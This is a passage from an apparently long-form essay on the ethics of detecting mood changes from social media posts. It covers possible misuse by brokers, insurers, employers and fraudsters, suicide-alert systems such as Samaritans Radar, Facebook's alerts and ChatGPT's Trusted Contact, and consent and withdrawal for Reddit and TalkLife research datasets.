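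A data broker can sell a list of people with depression for years. If brokers could detect changes in mood, they could also sell a list of people whose mood had dropped that week. This list would lose its value quickly but might sell for more while it was fresh. The broker would need a steady supply of posts, either by collecting public ones or by buying them from a platform or an app. Kim's study shows that some sellers offer mental-health data, but not that any of them derive it from changes in people's posts, so this use is still only a fear.

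An insurance claim can depend on when an illness began. If a model dated the start of Maya's decline to a week before she bought a policy, an insurer might argue that her illness came first. It could also cite a run of cheerful posts as evidence that she had recovered. In a similar case in Canada in 2009, Nathalie Blanchard, who was on long-term sick leave for depression, told the broadcaster CBC that the insurer Manulife had stopped her benefits and cited Facebook photos of her on holiday and at a party. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of information on sites such as Facebook.

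Whatever the full reasons for that decision, the inference from the photos is weak, because people with depression also go to parties. A model could make the same mistake on a larger scale. The best TalkLife model of 2022 found switches mostly in posts that sounded happy, so an insurer looking for signs of recovery would have found many in its results.

### Employers and universities

An employer who knew that an employee's mood had collapsed could pass them over for a promotion or choose that week to push them to resign. Recruiters could do something similar with applicants' public posts. Employers may also have access to work chat, and sometimes to wearable data, which would reveal more than posts alone. De Choudhury describes a study that combined over 300,000 Facebook posts with data from wearable sensors, smartphones and Bluetooth trackers for 750 people. Its predictions correlated with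 their self-reported mood, stress and anxiety at 0.3 to 0.4. Correlations of that size are interesting in research but far too weak for judging one employee, and an employer who saw only a score on a dashboard might not know this.

The use of such predictions against individual workers remains a fear for now, but some universities have already paid for software that monitors students' posts. In 2022 the Dallas Morning News reported that at least 37 US colleges had used a service called Social Sentinel since 2015. The company sold it as a way to detect threats of violence and self-harm, but the newspaper found that some colleges had also used it to watch student protests. The company's owner, Navigate360, disputed the reporting as inaccurate and outdated. If the newspaper was right, campus officials repurposed a safety tool without needing any new access, and a system that dated each student's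 low points could be repurposed in the same way.

### Police and immigration authorities

Governments can demand access to posts that a company would have to buy. Since June 2025 the United States has told applicants for student visas to make their social media profiles public so that officials can examine them. The stated aim is to find security threats and hostility towards the country, and the announcement did not mention mental health. But these are the same posts that a model would need to detect a change in an applicant's mental health.

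In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that US Customs and Border Protection had bought tools from Fivecast, a company that claimed they could detect "sentiment and emotion" in online posts. One chart in the company's material showed peaks of anger and disgust in a person's posts over several months, very close to a timeline with escalations marked. The agency said it analysed public information about travellers who might threaten safety, security or lawful trade. The purchase is documented, but it isn't clear whether an officer has ever stopped someone because of such a chart.

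Officials have acted on mental-health information from other sources. In 2013 a US border officer at Toronto's airport refused entry to Ellen Richardson, a Canadian on her way to a cruise, because she had been hospitalized for depression the year before. Ontario's privacy commissioner reported in 2014 that police in the province had been entering suicide attempts in a national database that US border officials could search. A flag based on someone's posts could reach border officials the same way if a platform or a worried contact passed it to the police, and it would be less reliable than a record of an actual emergency.

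### Partners, harassers and fraudsters

An abusive partner usually needs no special access, because they already follow the account or know the password. They also know the person's history, so a model might add little. Sam knows why Maya was unhappy on day 3 without any software. But if he had stopped reading her posts and relied on a program to alert him, he might still learn something from an alert about day 8, when she posted in the small hours and nobody was with her.

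A stranger would gain much more. Fraudsters who pose as a new partner or a sympathetic investor have to find people who are lonely or recently bereaved, and reading thousands of accounts by hand takes too long. A model could sort the accounts in an afternoon. Even the small general-purpose model that Zhyrko and colleagues tested found nearly all escalations. Most of its flags were wrong, but a fraudster can move on when someone doesn't reply. Harassers could use the same method to choose when to send abuse.

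These fears are about what someone could do with posts, but criminals have already exploited people using stolen clinical records. In 2020 an extortionist who had obtained patient files from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed patients individually and threatened to publish their therapy notes, many of which described the worst periods of their lives, unless they paid. The threat worked because the notes were accurate and private. Flags based on public posts would be neither, so they would be more useful for choosing a victim than for blackmailing one.

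### When other people's replies give the event away

Someone who wants to know why a person's mood changed can often find out from what that person's friends post. The congratulations and condolences that Li and colleagues used to detect life events can also reveal an event that someone has tried to keep private. Suppose Maya's account is protected, so only approved followers can see her posts. A friend with a public account replies, "So sorry about you and Sam." Anyone can read the reply, which shows her account, the kind of event and roughly when it happened. If Maya deletes her post, the reply stays up, and only the friend can remove it.

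In *Loose Tweets* (2011), Huina Mao and colleagues studied tweets that revealed holiday plans, drunkenness and medical conditions. They distinguished between people who gave away their own information and people who gave away someone else's. A tweet about a relative's illness, for example, can expose someone who has never had an account. They also trained classifiers to find such tweets automatically as they appeared, to show that a burglar or a police force could do the same.

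In *Analysing Privacy Leakage of Life Events on Twitter* (2020), Dilara Keküllüoğlu and colleagues measured how often replies reveal life events. They collected 635,000 tweets containing "happy for you" over four months and found that roughly a tenth celebrated a life event, from marriages to recovery from surgery. About 8% of those were addressed to protected accounts. The researchers searched only for that phrase, so the figures leave out condolences, which would be more useful to someone looking for people in distress.

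Neither study found anyone exploiting the leaks, but both show that the information is available and takes little skill to find. They also show the limits of telling people to be careful about what they post, because in these cases someone else posts the information.

Posts can be used to infer other people's traits as well as events in their lives. Aladağ and colleagues had psychiatrists label Reddit posts, and two of the labels were for posts in which the writer described someone else as showing narcissistic traits or asked whether they did. That person might be an ex-husband or a manager who doesn't know the post exists. If a system could link such posts to a name, that person would have a record based entirely on what someone wrote about them in anger.

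### Would anyone find out if a research model were misused?

BetterHelp and Cerebral worked with customer data, border officials used a police database, and Facebook analysed its own users. None of these cases involved a research model for detecting moments of change.

Supporters of the research can take some comfort that the organisations with the most power to exploit people's moods have better sources than public posts. A platform can see deleted photos and private messages, and a therapy app can ask its users how they feel. Meta probably didn't need an academic paper on TalkLife to detect changes in its users' moods. Any new ability the research provides would mainly help people who have only public posts to work with, such as fraudsters, small data brokers and suspicious employers.

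Those people are also the hardest to catch. Most of the known cases came to light because an insider leaked a document, a journalist investigated or a regulator had the power to demand records. The people affected seldom found out on their own. If Maya sees an ad for a gambling site on day 7, she can't tell whether a model chose her or whether everyone in her town saw it. A rejected job applicant rarely learns the reason, and a bereaved person whom a fraudster befriends may think the timing is a coincidence.

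This makes the lack of a known case weak evidence that no misuse has occurred. If you think there is a 50% chance that someone has misused a moment-of-change model, and a 5% chance that such misuse would become public, then not having heard of a case should lower your estimate only to about 49%. These figures are invented, and a large commercial operation would be much more likely to be discovered because it would involve many employees, contracts and customers. The lack of a known case is therefore stronger evidence that no big company has built a business on these models than that no man has run a few hundred of his ex-girlfriend's posts through a chatbot.

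## Can acting on a flag to help someone do harm?

Maya's sister arrives more than two days after Maya posted that she saw no point in anything. If a friend or a crisis service had received a flag that night, someone might have reached her sooner. People build alerts for this purpose, but an alert can also send the police to someone who is fine or reveal a person's private distress to an ex-partner.

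### The case for getting in touch

Some people write about suicide in public before they attempt it. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, the British helpline charity Samaritans knew of several people who had done so on Twitter, received no response and gone on to kill themselves. Missing such a warning is a worse mistake than making an unnecessary phone call to a friend, because a death cannot be undone.

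Clinicians often don't see such warnings. Most Americans who meet the criteria for a mental illness get no treatment or too little, De Choudhury writes, and Black and Hispanic people are less likely than others to get therapy. Even weekly appointments leave long gaps. Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall by the hour, explains Matthew Nock, a Harvard psychologist who studies suicide, in PRIM&R's podcast *Ethical Challenges in Suicide Research with Matthew Nock, PhD*. And some patients don't tell their therapist about these thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and later died by suicide.

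These cases show that people miss warnings, but there is less evidence on whether contact prompted by a flag helps. Nock points to several randomised trials in which asking people about suicide did not, on average, increase their distress or suicidal thoughts. These results weigh against the common worry that a friend might plant the idea by asking. However, the people in those trials had agreed to take part in research, so the results are weaker evidence about the effects of an unexpected message from a company.

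De Choudhury also describes a 2017 study of replies in Reddit's mental-health communities. People who received comments that built up their self-esteem or made them feel part of a group were less likely to later post about suicide. No model had prompted the comments, and although the researchers compared similar people, they couldn't rule out every other difference between them.

The most direct evidence comes from Nock's own studies, which follow high-risk patients through a phone app. When some participants attempted suicide during monitoring, his team located them and connected them with emergency services. He describes one recent participant who survived. That case is hard to dismiss, but these patients had reported their own risk when asked, rather than having it inferred from their posts.

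Companies mostly publish the number of times they called for help, which doesn't show how many of those people were in danger or how they were a month later. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says such calls have saved lives, and some probably have. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare flagged people who were contacted with similar people who weren't, and few would be willing to withhold contact. Nock's team is running a more acceptable comparison, between a call from a human and an automated conversation.

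### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans launched Radar, a free web app for Twitter users, on 29 October 2014. Radar searched the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed. It looked for phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to", according to BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet, asked if they were worried and offered advice on what to say. In its launch announcement, Samaritans (2014) called this a second chance to see a tweet that a friend might otherwise have missed.

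Radar did not notify the people whose tweets it searched, and the charity's website said so. Samaritans reasoned that the tweets were public and that subscribers could have seen them anyway. Many Twitter users with mental-health problems disagreed. Someone with forty followers who tweets at three in the morning can reasonably expect hardly anyone to see the tweet before newer ones replace it, but Radar could pick it out and send it to a subscriber's inbox.

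Radar also didn't check who was subscribing. Anyone could get alerts about the accounts they followed, so Sam could have signed up and waited for an email about Maya. A petition against the app warned that stalkers and bullies could use it to increase their abuse when their targets were "especially down". A former Samaritans volunteer made the same point and asked how likely people would be to tweet about their mental health if doing so alerted some of their followers. Under a respected charity's name, Radar offered the kind of information that a harasser would otherwise need a model to get.

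At first only organisations could ask Samaritans to exclude their tweets, because some used the trigger phrases frequently. After the complaints, the charity let individuals ask too. But they still had to hear about Radar first, then write to a suicide-prevention charity to say they didn't want it to monitor them.

The charity had spent a year developing Radar with academic advice, but most of its testers were connected to the project and many were keen for it to succeed. This is according to a letter from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, which Information Rights and Wrongs published in *ICO* (2015). Such testers were unlikely to ask how a stalker would use Radar. The letter also refers to press reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine.

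Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later for any stress it had caused. According to its website, the charity closed the app for good in March 2015 and deleted its data. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with data-protection law. It also noted that nobody had complained of actual damage in the short time the app was running. People's distress about being watched is well documented, but the possibility that stalkers would subscribe to Radar remained a fear, perhaps only because Samaritans acted so quickly.

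### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook had long let users report posts that worried them, and in 2017 it began using a model to find such posts without waiting for a report. Card (2018) reports in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that early versions flagged too many jokes about wanting to die because of homework. The engineers solved this by training the model to distinguish posts that showed real danger from posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless.

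The model scores the text of a post and the comments below it. Comments like "Tell me where you are" were typical of the most urgent posts, while "I'm here for you" suggested less immediate danger. A second model combines these scores with the hour and the day of the week, because experts believe people commonly think about suicide in the early morning and on Sundays. Maya's post at 2.40 a.m. might therefore have scored higher than the same post at lunchtime.

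A trained reviewer then reads the flagged post. If the reviewer thinks the person is at risk, Facebook shows them a helpline number and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, the company may call local authorities, who can send someone to check on the person (a "wellness check"). Facebook's process avoids two of Radar's faults, because a human reviews each flagged post and the person's followers get no alert. But calling the authorities, its last resort, is far more drastic than sending an email.

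The company made over 100 such referrals in the month before it announced the system's expansion, according to Rosen (2017), *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*. A year later, its head of safety cited 3,500 reports in twelve months, or about ten a day, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) gives a total of over 19,000 worldwide for the previous year. This last figure isn't limited to posts that a model found, so the growth partly reflects a different way of counting. None of these sources gives the share of visits in which responders found someone in danger.

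Facebook excluded the European Union from its detection from the start. Instagram's policy chief for Europe later explained that regulators might regard the detection as a judgement about someone's mental health, which has special protection under European data-protection law. Ireland's regulator, which supervises the company in the EU, had "strongly cautioned" it against its first proposal, according to GDPR.Report's *European privacy laws to blame for continued self harm content says Instagram* (2020).

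A partial version arrived in the EU in November 2020. Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, says the technology could now hide posts that probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm, and delete the clearest cases automatically, but still could not send them to human reviewers. It could therefore remove a European's cry for help, and a reviewer would see the post only if another user reported it. Meta got permission to add human review in the UK in April 2022, when the EU was still excluded.

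This difference between regions could in principle have shown whether the alerts save lives. But the effect of a few thousand referrals a year, spread over many countries, would be very hard to detect in national suicide rates, which change for many other reasons.

### What Meta and OpenAI do in 2026

The newest alerts concern searches and conversations with chatbots, which people don't expect anyone else to see. Since early 2026, Instagram has told parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) says these alerts reached the EU in May and became available worldwide in August. Both the parent and the teenager learn in advance that the alerts exist.

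In July, Meta began alerting parents about what their teenagers write to its chatbot, Meta AI. A model picks out the conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta alerts the parent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, the company still sends the alert and accepts that some alerts will be needless. Meta also said it was building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers whose chats suggest an imminent risk of suicide.

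OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has taken a different approach. Its *Helping people when they need it most* said the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps this policy. The company notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to other people, but it points users in distress to crisis services and may notify a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The figure appeared in an announcement about violence and came without a breakdown, so it can't be compared with Meta's 19,000 suicide referrals.

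For adults, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to review the case within an hour. If they are also worried, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message contains no details of the chat, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

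In theory, this avoids nearly everything people disliked about Radar, but it helps only those who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find it difficult to set up. NPR also estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If 1% of them needed a human reviewer, there would be 10,000 cases a week, or about 60 an hour around the clock. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

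Alerts to parents have also had problems. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the notifications had not gone out when they should have. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens that same month and given it that rating. An unreliable alert system can do more harm than none if parents who have switched it on take silence to mean that their child is well.

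### What can follow an alert

A mistaken flag can lead to an unwanted police visit. Alicia Raimundo, a Canadian staying in a New York hotel, posted song lyrics on Facebook, and an acquaintance reported them as suicidal. Police came to her room, took away anything sharp and stayed for two hours, according to The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017). She had attempted suicide years before but wasn't struggling that day. Even someone who knew her misread the post, and a model has less information. A higher share of false flags will lead to more such visits unless the company's reviewers catch the mistakes.

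Hospital treatment can follow too. Gizmodo's *Facebook expands suicide prevention program* describes a case that Facebook publicised as a success, in which police in New York State traced a woman through her phone after an alert from the company and took her to hospital. In Mumbai, police reportedly went to a young man's home after a similar alert. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* points out that Indian law lets police authorise psychiatric intervention against a person's will. In MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015), a Reddit user said he was hospitalised against his will after he posted about suicidal thoughts, but the only evidence is his own account, and a model doesn't seem to have flagged him.

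The same article notes that suicide risk rises sharply after psychiatric hospitalisation. Hospitals admit people who are already in great danger, so this does not show that they cause the rise. Still, someone hospitalised against their will because of a post may be less willing to ask for help afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, a law journal article, lists a paradoxical increase in suicide risk among the dangers of these systems, along with needless confinement and violent confrontations with the police. These risks are plausible, but I would not count them as documented effects of automated flags.

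Neighbours and others in the house can also see from a police car outside that something is wrong. Alerts to parents are meant to reveal this. Such an alert can be just what is needed, as with one TalkLife user in the 2022 data who planned to hurt themselves once their parents had gone out. But the same alert could make home less safe for a teenager whose distress is about their parents. That danger is a concern for now, and human review doesn't remove it, because a reviewer who reads the chat correctly may still know little about the family.

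People may also respond by saying less. Several of Radar's critics said they would have to censor themselves, and some warned that it would drive people off Twitter and away from friends who understood them. People who posted less would get fewer supportive replies, which may protect them, as the Reddit study suggests, and the models would have less to detect. Radar closed too soon to show whether people posted less, so the only evidence is what its critics expected. At the launch, Samaritans had the opposite worry, that ignoring these conversations would drive them underground.

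### Old datasets and live studies

Researchers who work with archived posts may be unable to contact a user who seems to need help. An annotator of the TalkLife data could open a timeline and find a user begging for someone to text them, in a post that might be years old. The annotator has no name or handle because the data are de-identified, which protects the user from exposure but also prevents a worried reader from getting in touch. The platform might still be able to match the post to an account, but by then the user may have recovered, and a message would mainly tell them that strangers had been reading about their crisis.

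A researcher working with live data can no longer say that it is too late to intervene. Nock paused his phone-monitoring research because neither he nor the field had clear standards for when to step in. He asked the US National Institute of Mental Health to help convene a meeting of researchers, clinicians, lawyers, ethics board members and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The group published its consensus statement in 2021.

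In Nock's studies, participants rate their risk from 0 to 10, and the team intervenes at 8. Some clinicians would prefer 5. Other people object to any intervention, because it changes the behaviour that the study is meant to observe. Nock accepts that drawback, and recalls someone at a meeting asking the others what they would want if the participant were their child. The team promises to try to respond within 24 hours, but is often much faster and sometimes responds within 20 minutes. It also tells participants which hours it monitors and that it can't replace a clinical service.

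This duty is manageable because the participants have agreed to it and the team knows how to reach them. A researcher who collects strangers' public posts as they appear has neither their consent nor their contact details, yet could read a post like Maya's within minutes. Ignoring it seems callous, and replying would reveal that someone had been watching her. The safest course is to decide before collection starts who will read urgent flags and what they will do, or to use only posts old enough that nobody would expect the team to intervene.

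### Who should see the flag?

The harm that a flag can do depends heavily on who receives it.

| Recipient | Example | Who chooses the recipient? | Likely cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Helpline message on Facebook | Nobody else is involved | A moment's irritation |
| A nominated adult | Trusted Contact | The user, in advance | An awkward conversation |
| A parent | Instagram and ChatGPT alerts | The family, when it links the accounts | Alarm at home, lost trust |
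| A follower | Samaritans Radar | The follower, in secret | Unwanted attention |
| Emergency services | Meta's referrals | The company | A police visit, possibly hospital |

A flag that only the user sees is the easiest to defend, because it reveals nothing new to anyone else and the user can ignore it if it is wrong. It might still upset someone to read that their mental health seems to be getting worse. The trials on asking about suicide don't rule this out, since being asked a question is gentler than being told you are getting worse. The bigger weakness is that the flag leaves the next step to a person who may be too exhausted to act or may no longer care. Maya, who has just cancelled on everyone because it is "easier for them", might well close a message that suggests calling a friend.

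Sending the flag to someone else can overcome this, but accuracy alone won't make it safe. With Radar, a correct alert that reached a stalker was more dangerous than a false one. Letting users choose the recipient helps a great deal, but they make that choice when they are feeling well. On day 1, Maya would probably have nominated Sam. Unless she remembered to change the setting after he moved out, a message on day 8 would have gone to him, even though his departure began her decline. Trusted Contact lets users change their choice at any time, and a reminder every few months would make them more likely to do so.

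Opt-in features can't reach people who are determined that nobody should know. The remaining options are to send them a message they may ignore or to alert someone they didn't choose. An alert is easiest to justify when a trained person has read the posts, the danger appears immediate and the responder is equipped to help. A detected change of mood does not, on its own, meet any of these conditions.

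## Did the people whose posts are analysed agree to it?

Someone who sets up Trusted Contact has agreed to the monitoring and chosen who will hear about it. Most of the people whose posts went into the moment-of-change datasets had no such choice. They posted on TalkLife or Reddit, and researchers later got the posts from the company or copied them from the public site.

Whether they agreed depends on what the agreement has to cover. When Maya writes at 2.40 a.m. that she doesn't see the point of any of this, she may accept that strangers will read it, because the forum is public. She may also accept that a university will collect the post for research. Inferring her mental state goes further, because it produces something she never wrote, such as the date her mood collapsed. Acting on that inference, for example by calling her sister or the police, goes further still. Maya could agree to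 the reading and collecting but refuse the rest, or accept the inference as long as nobody acts on it.

### What the platforms tell their users

In the March 2023 version of its public research page, TalkLife said that it worked only with universities and research institutes, that an ethics committee had to approve every project, and that all the data were de-identified. One listed project, at the Alan Turing Institute, involved two of the researchers behind the 2022 TalkLife paper. The project's stated aim was to model changes in people's language and behaviour "as a proxy for assessing mental well-being". A user who found this page could have learned that researchers were collecting posts and inferring mental states from them. The page also listed Microsoft Research, which the user might not have expected to count as a research institute.

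The page also says that users give additional consent before they take part in a survey in the app. For posts they have already written, TalkLife seems to rely on its general privacy policy. Users therefore have less control over the use of their posts, where they need it more, because they can skip a survey question but their timeline may reveal things they would never have told a researcher. The page also says that every effort will be made to avoid disrupting users' experience, so a user could reasonably assume that no researcher would contact them about a particular post.

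Reddit users know that strangers can read their posts, because most of Reddit's forums are open to anyone. Reddit once let anyone download posts through its programming interface, but now grants access case by case, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). In May 2024 the company published a policy on the use of its public content. The policy requires a contract for commercial use but still supports research, according to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*. Organisations that license the data may not use deleted posts or make content available to law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024).

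These rules set out what Reddit allows other organisations to do with the posts. They may protect Maya from some uses, but they don't show that she agreed to the others. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) explains that European copyright law lets research organisations mine material they can lawfully access, even if a platform's terms forbid it. Data-protection law still applies to public posts, but it allows research on grounds other than consent.

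### The same Reddit users in 2022, 2025 and 2026

For the 2022 shared task, the organisers collected every public post in Reddit's mental-health forums from 2015 to 2021. They then obtained the posting histories of 83,000 people who had posted there at least ten times. Tsakalidis and colleagues searched these histories for two-month periods with 10 to 125 posts, of which between 17% and 82% were in mental-health forums. They found 1,114 such periods, drew 150 at random and kept 139, written by 83 people. The labelled data therefore include about one in a thousand of the people whose histories they had gathered.

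Because of the 82% limit, at least 18% of each of these timelines came from forums about other subjects. Someone who asked about medication in one forum and talked about football in another may not have expected anyone to combine those posts. Combining them helps a model learn how the person usually writes, but it also lets a reader learn more about the person than the members of either forum knew.

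Tseriotou and colleagues reused 40 of the timelines in 2025, after shortening the longest. Two master's students in clinical psychology added well-being scores and summaries to the 437 remaining posts. More people saw the posts with each round. The organisers accepted 53 participants in 2022, and 69 registered in 2025.

The 2026 task also used posts by 40 people. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* describes the data as a subset of a 2022 dataset. These may well be the same 40 people, though neither that paper nor the one by Ziaei Bideh and colleagues confirms it.

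Even if someone had agreed to the 2022 study, that agreement wouldn't obviously have covered a summary of their psychological functioning written three years later. Someone who posted in 2015 could hardly have foreseen any of this, since researchers had not yet defined the task and the language models that teams used in 2026 did not exist.

The research also aims to do more than describe these forty people. Tseriotou and colleagues hope for "just-in-time" interventions, and Buyanov and colleagues write that such models could identify users with mental-health problems at scale so that they can get targeted help. People who weren't asked are thus helping to build these systems, which might one day contact others who haven't been asked either.

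### What withdrawal could mean

Suppose Maya wrote her posts on Reddit in 2019 and deleted post 7 after researchers had copied it. The post disappears from the site but stays in the dataset. People may be uncomfortable leaving a post up even under a false name. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* describes people deleting posts from throwaway accounts, which they create for temporary use.

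Reddit's 2024 ban on using deleted posts applies to organisations that license its data, and it came two years after the shared task. The organisers could follow the same rule voluntarily, but they would have to keep a list linking each timeline to an account and check regularly whether the posts were still online. De-identification makes this difficult because, without the handles, nobody who holds the data can easily find Maya's timeline, even if she asks them to remove it.

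She might also have to ask more than one group. The 2022 organisers found that one of their new timelines was identical to one in an older University of Maryland dataset. They removed the duplicate, but that person's posts had already been collected twice, probably without the person knowing about either collection.

According to TalkLife's help pages, users can delete their account in the settings, and the company then erases it permanently within 15 days. They can also ask its data protection officer to delete their personal data. If a university already has a licensed copy, however, someone has to pass the request on, and the university has to work out which posts it concerns.

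Some services explain these limits in advance. PicnicHealth's *What happens to my survey data if I cancel my account* tells users that the company will stop sharing their survey data with new researchers but can't retrieve what earlier ones have received. MIT Media Lab's *Sphere is a social media platform* describes a social network that is also a research project. Before its users write anything, they learn that a post they delete will disappear from view but that the researchers will keep it for analysis.

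When someone withdraws from an old dataset, researchers can usually only leave that person's timeline out of future releases. They can't undo published results or retrain every model that was trained on the posts. Removing one person from a test set of ten also changes the test, so new scores are no longer quite comparable with old ones. That inconvenience is a poor reason to keep a record of someone's breakdown after they have asked for its removal.

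Some of the people who posted were children. Someone who was 15 in 2015 is now about 26 and may feel differently about what they wrote. Researchers often can't tell who was a minor, because Reddit accounts don't usually show an age. TalkLife calls itself a community "dedicated to youth mental health conversations" and states on its legal compliance page that its services are designed for people aged 16 and above.

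*What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers and AI companions, gives as one reason for not seeking consent that many posters were minors, whom the researchers would have had to contact about sensitive things they had disclosed. This is a fair concern, since a message from an unknown adult about a private crisis could frighten a teenager. But a 15-year-old is also less likely than an adult to understand what might happen to a public post, so it is harder to treat posting as agreement.

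Some people who posted in the suicide-support forum may have since died. Their accounts look like those of people who lost interest in Reddit. Relatives might object to the research or be glad that the posts could do some good, but many won't know the account exists. A researcher who found them would have to tell them about posts the person may have kept secret from them.

People who only commented on others' posts aren't in the timelines newly collected from Reddit in 2022, which contain posts but no comments. However, the TalkLife annotators could see replies, and the 2022 task also used some data that included comments, taken from eRisk, a series of competitions on detecting mental-health risks early. One task in the 2026 edition of eRisk uses what everyone in a conversation wrote to judge whether one of them is depressed, so a stranger's supportive reply becomes part of the evidence about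 someone else's illness.

HealthUnlocked, a network of health forums, hides the names of people who close their accounts but leaves their posts and replies up, so that the support they gave is still there for others. That can be a good reason for a forum to keep posts after their author leaves, but it is a much weaker reason for a research dataset, which people don't use for support.

### The case for going ahead without asking

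The Reddit posts were public, and Oh and colleagues note that legal precedents have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in publicly accessible content. That is a good answer to someone who objects to strangers reading their posts. It does little to justify inferring changes in their mental health, because a visitor to a single forum could not have seen two months of posts from several forums with the mood changes marked.

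A second argument is that researchers can't reach everyone. Many of the 83,000 Reddit users will have abandoned their accounts. Others might be upset by a message about posts from a time they would rather forget, or might share a device with someone who would see it. Response rates can also be poor; Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) report in *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* that very few people responded when they tried to recruit interviewees through anonymous mental-health forums. Ethics boards can waive consent for reasons like these.

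But the organisers needed labels for only 83 of these people. They could have found the 1,114 suitable periods with an automatic search and asked the people who wrote the posts for permission before anyone read or labelled them. With permission for only one in ten of these periods, the organisers would have had over 100 timelines, more than twice as many as in the 2025 task. The 2022 study that compared tweets with depression questionnaires recruited 1,006 people who agreed to share their tweets, so consent is feasible for datasets of this size. The automatic search would still have collected thousands of histories without permission, and some of the requests for permission might have caused distress, but far fewer people would have had strangers studying their mental state without their agreement.

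Asking for consent can also distort the data. Someone who has given up on everything probably won't reply to a researcher, so a dataset of people who said yes might lack the timelines that matter most for preventing suicide. A model trained on it could miss the people in greatest danger. Researchers would struggle to measure the problem, because they would need data on people who refused or didn't answer. But data collected without consent are unrepresentative too, so this bias would add to several that already exist. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users differ from the general population, and the 2022 organisers kept only timelines that suited their task.

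The last argument against requiring consent is that these models might eventually lead to earlier help for people at risk, and people in distress would suffer if asking for consent delayed that help. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the benefit is, and so far there is little evidence that contacting people after a model flags them helps. The posts in the datasets are also years old, so the benefit would go to people other than those who wrote them. Many people would accept that for a good cause, but we usually let them make that choice.

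### Nissenbaum's account of privacy

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that people share information in particular settings, such as a clinic, a family or a workplace, and that each setting has norms about how information should travel. On this view, a post is not free for any use just because it is public. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her symptoms but not to tell her employer. An employer who obtained this information would violate her privacy even if she had described her symptoms to a dozen people.

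Applying the idea means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Suppose Maya writes her seventh post in a support forum. She tells other members how she feels tonight, on the understanding that people there listen and try to help. When researchers build a timeline from the post, the recipients become annotators and competing teams, and the information now includes a mood label or a well-being score. The terms also change, because these readers can't reply to her and she doesn't know they exist.

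On this account, the fact that a forum is public doesn't settle whether its members agreed to have their posts analysed. The 2022 selection rule looks especially questionable because it was designed to join posts from forums with different norms. TalkLife describes its culture as one of "giving and getting" help, which suggests a similar expectation among its members, although the company also mentions research on the same page.

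Nissenbaum accepts that a new use of information can be justified, even if it departs from existing norms, when it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. A support forum exists to help people in distress, so research that improved that help might pass this test, but selling the same timelines to an insurer would clearly fail it.

Her account also relies on knowing what the norms are, and members of the same forum may disagree about whether a post is a message to fellow sufferers or a public statement. Researchers can't settle this by imagining what they would want in Maya's place, so it makes sense to ask people in her position.

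### What people say when researchers ask them

Mikal and colleagues held five focus groups in the western United States in 2015 with 26 Twitter users, 16 of whom said they had been diagnosed with depression. Most participants were fairly positive about using public tweets to track depression across a population, provided the results were anonymous and combined. Many thought that someone who left an account public had in effect agreed to this.

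However, some of them misunderstood what they were supposed to have agreed to. A few thought their old tweets were out of reach if they had deleted them or had posted too many for anyone to scroll back that far. One participant called the terms and conditions "a wall of text that no one ever reads", and the groups wanted Twitter to explain plainly at sign-up how people's data would be used. The researchers point out that people who know less about the internet are less likely to protect their posts. Treating an open account as consent would therefore count these people as consenting more often than people who understand the internet better.

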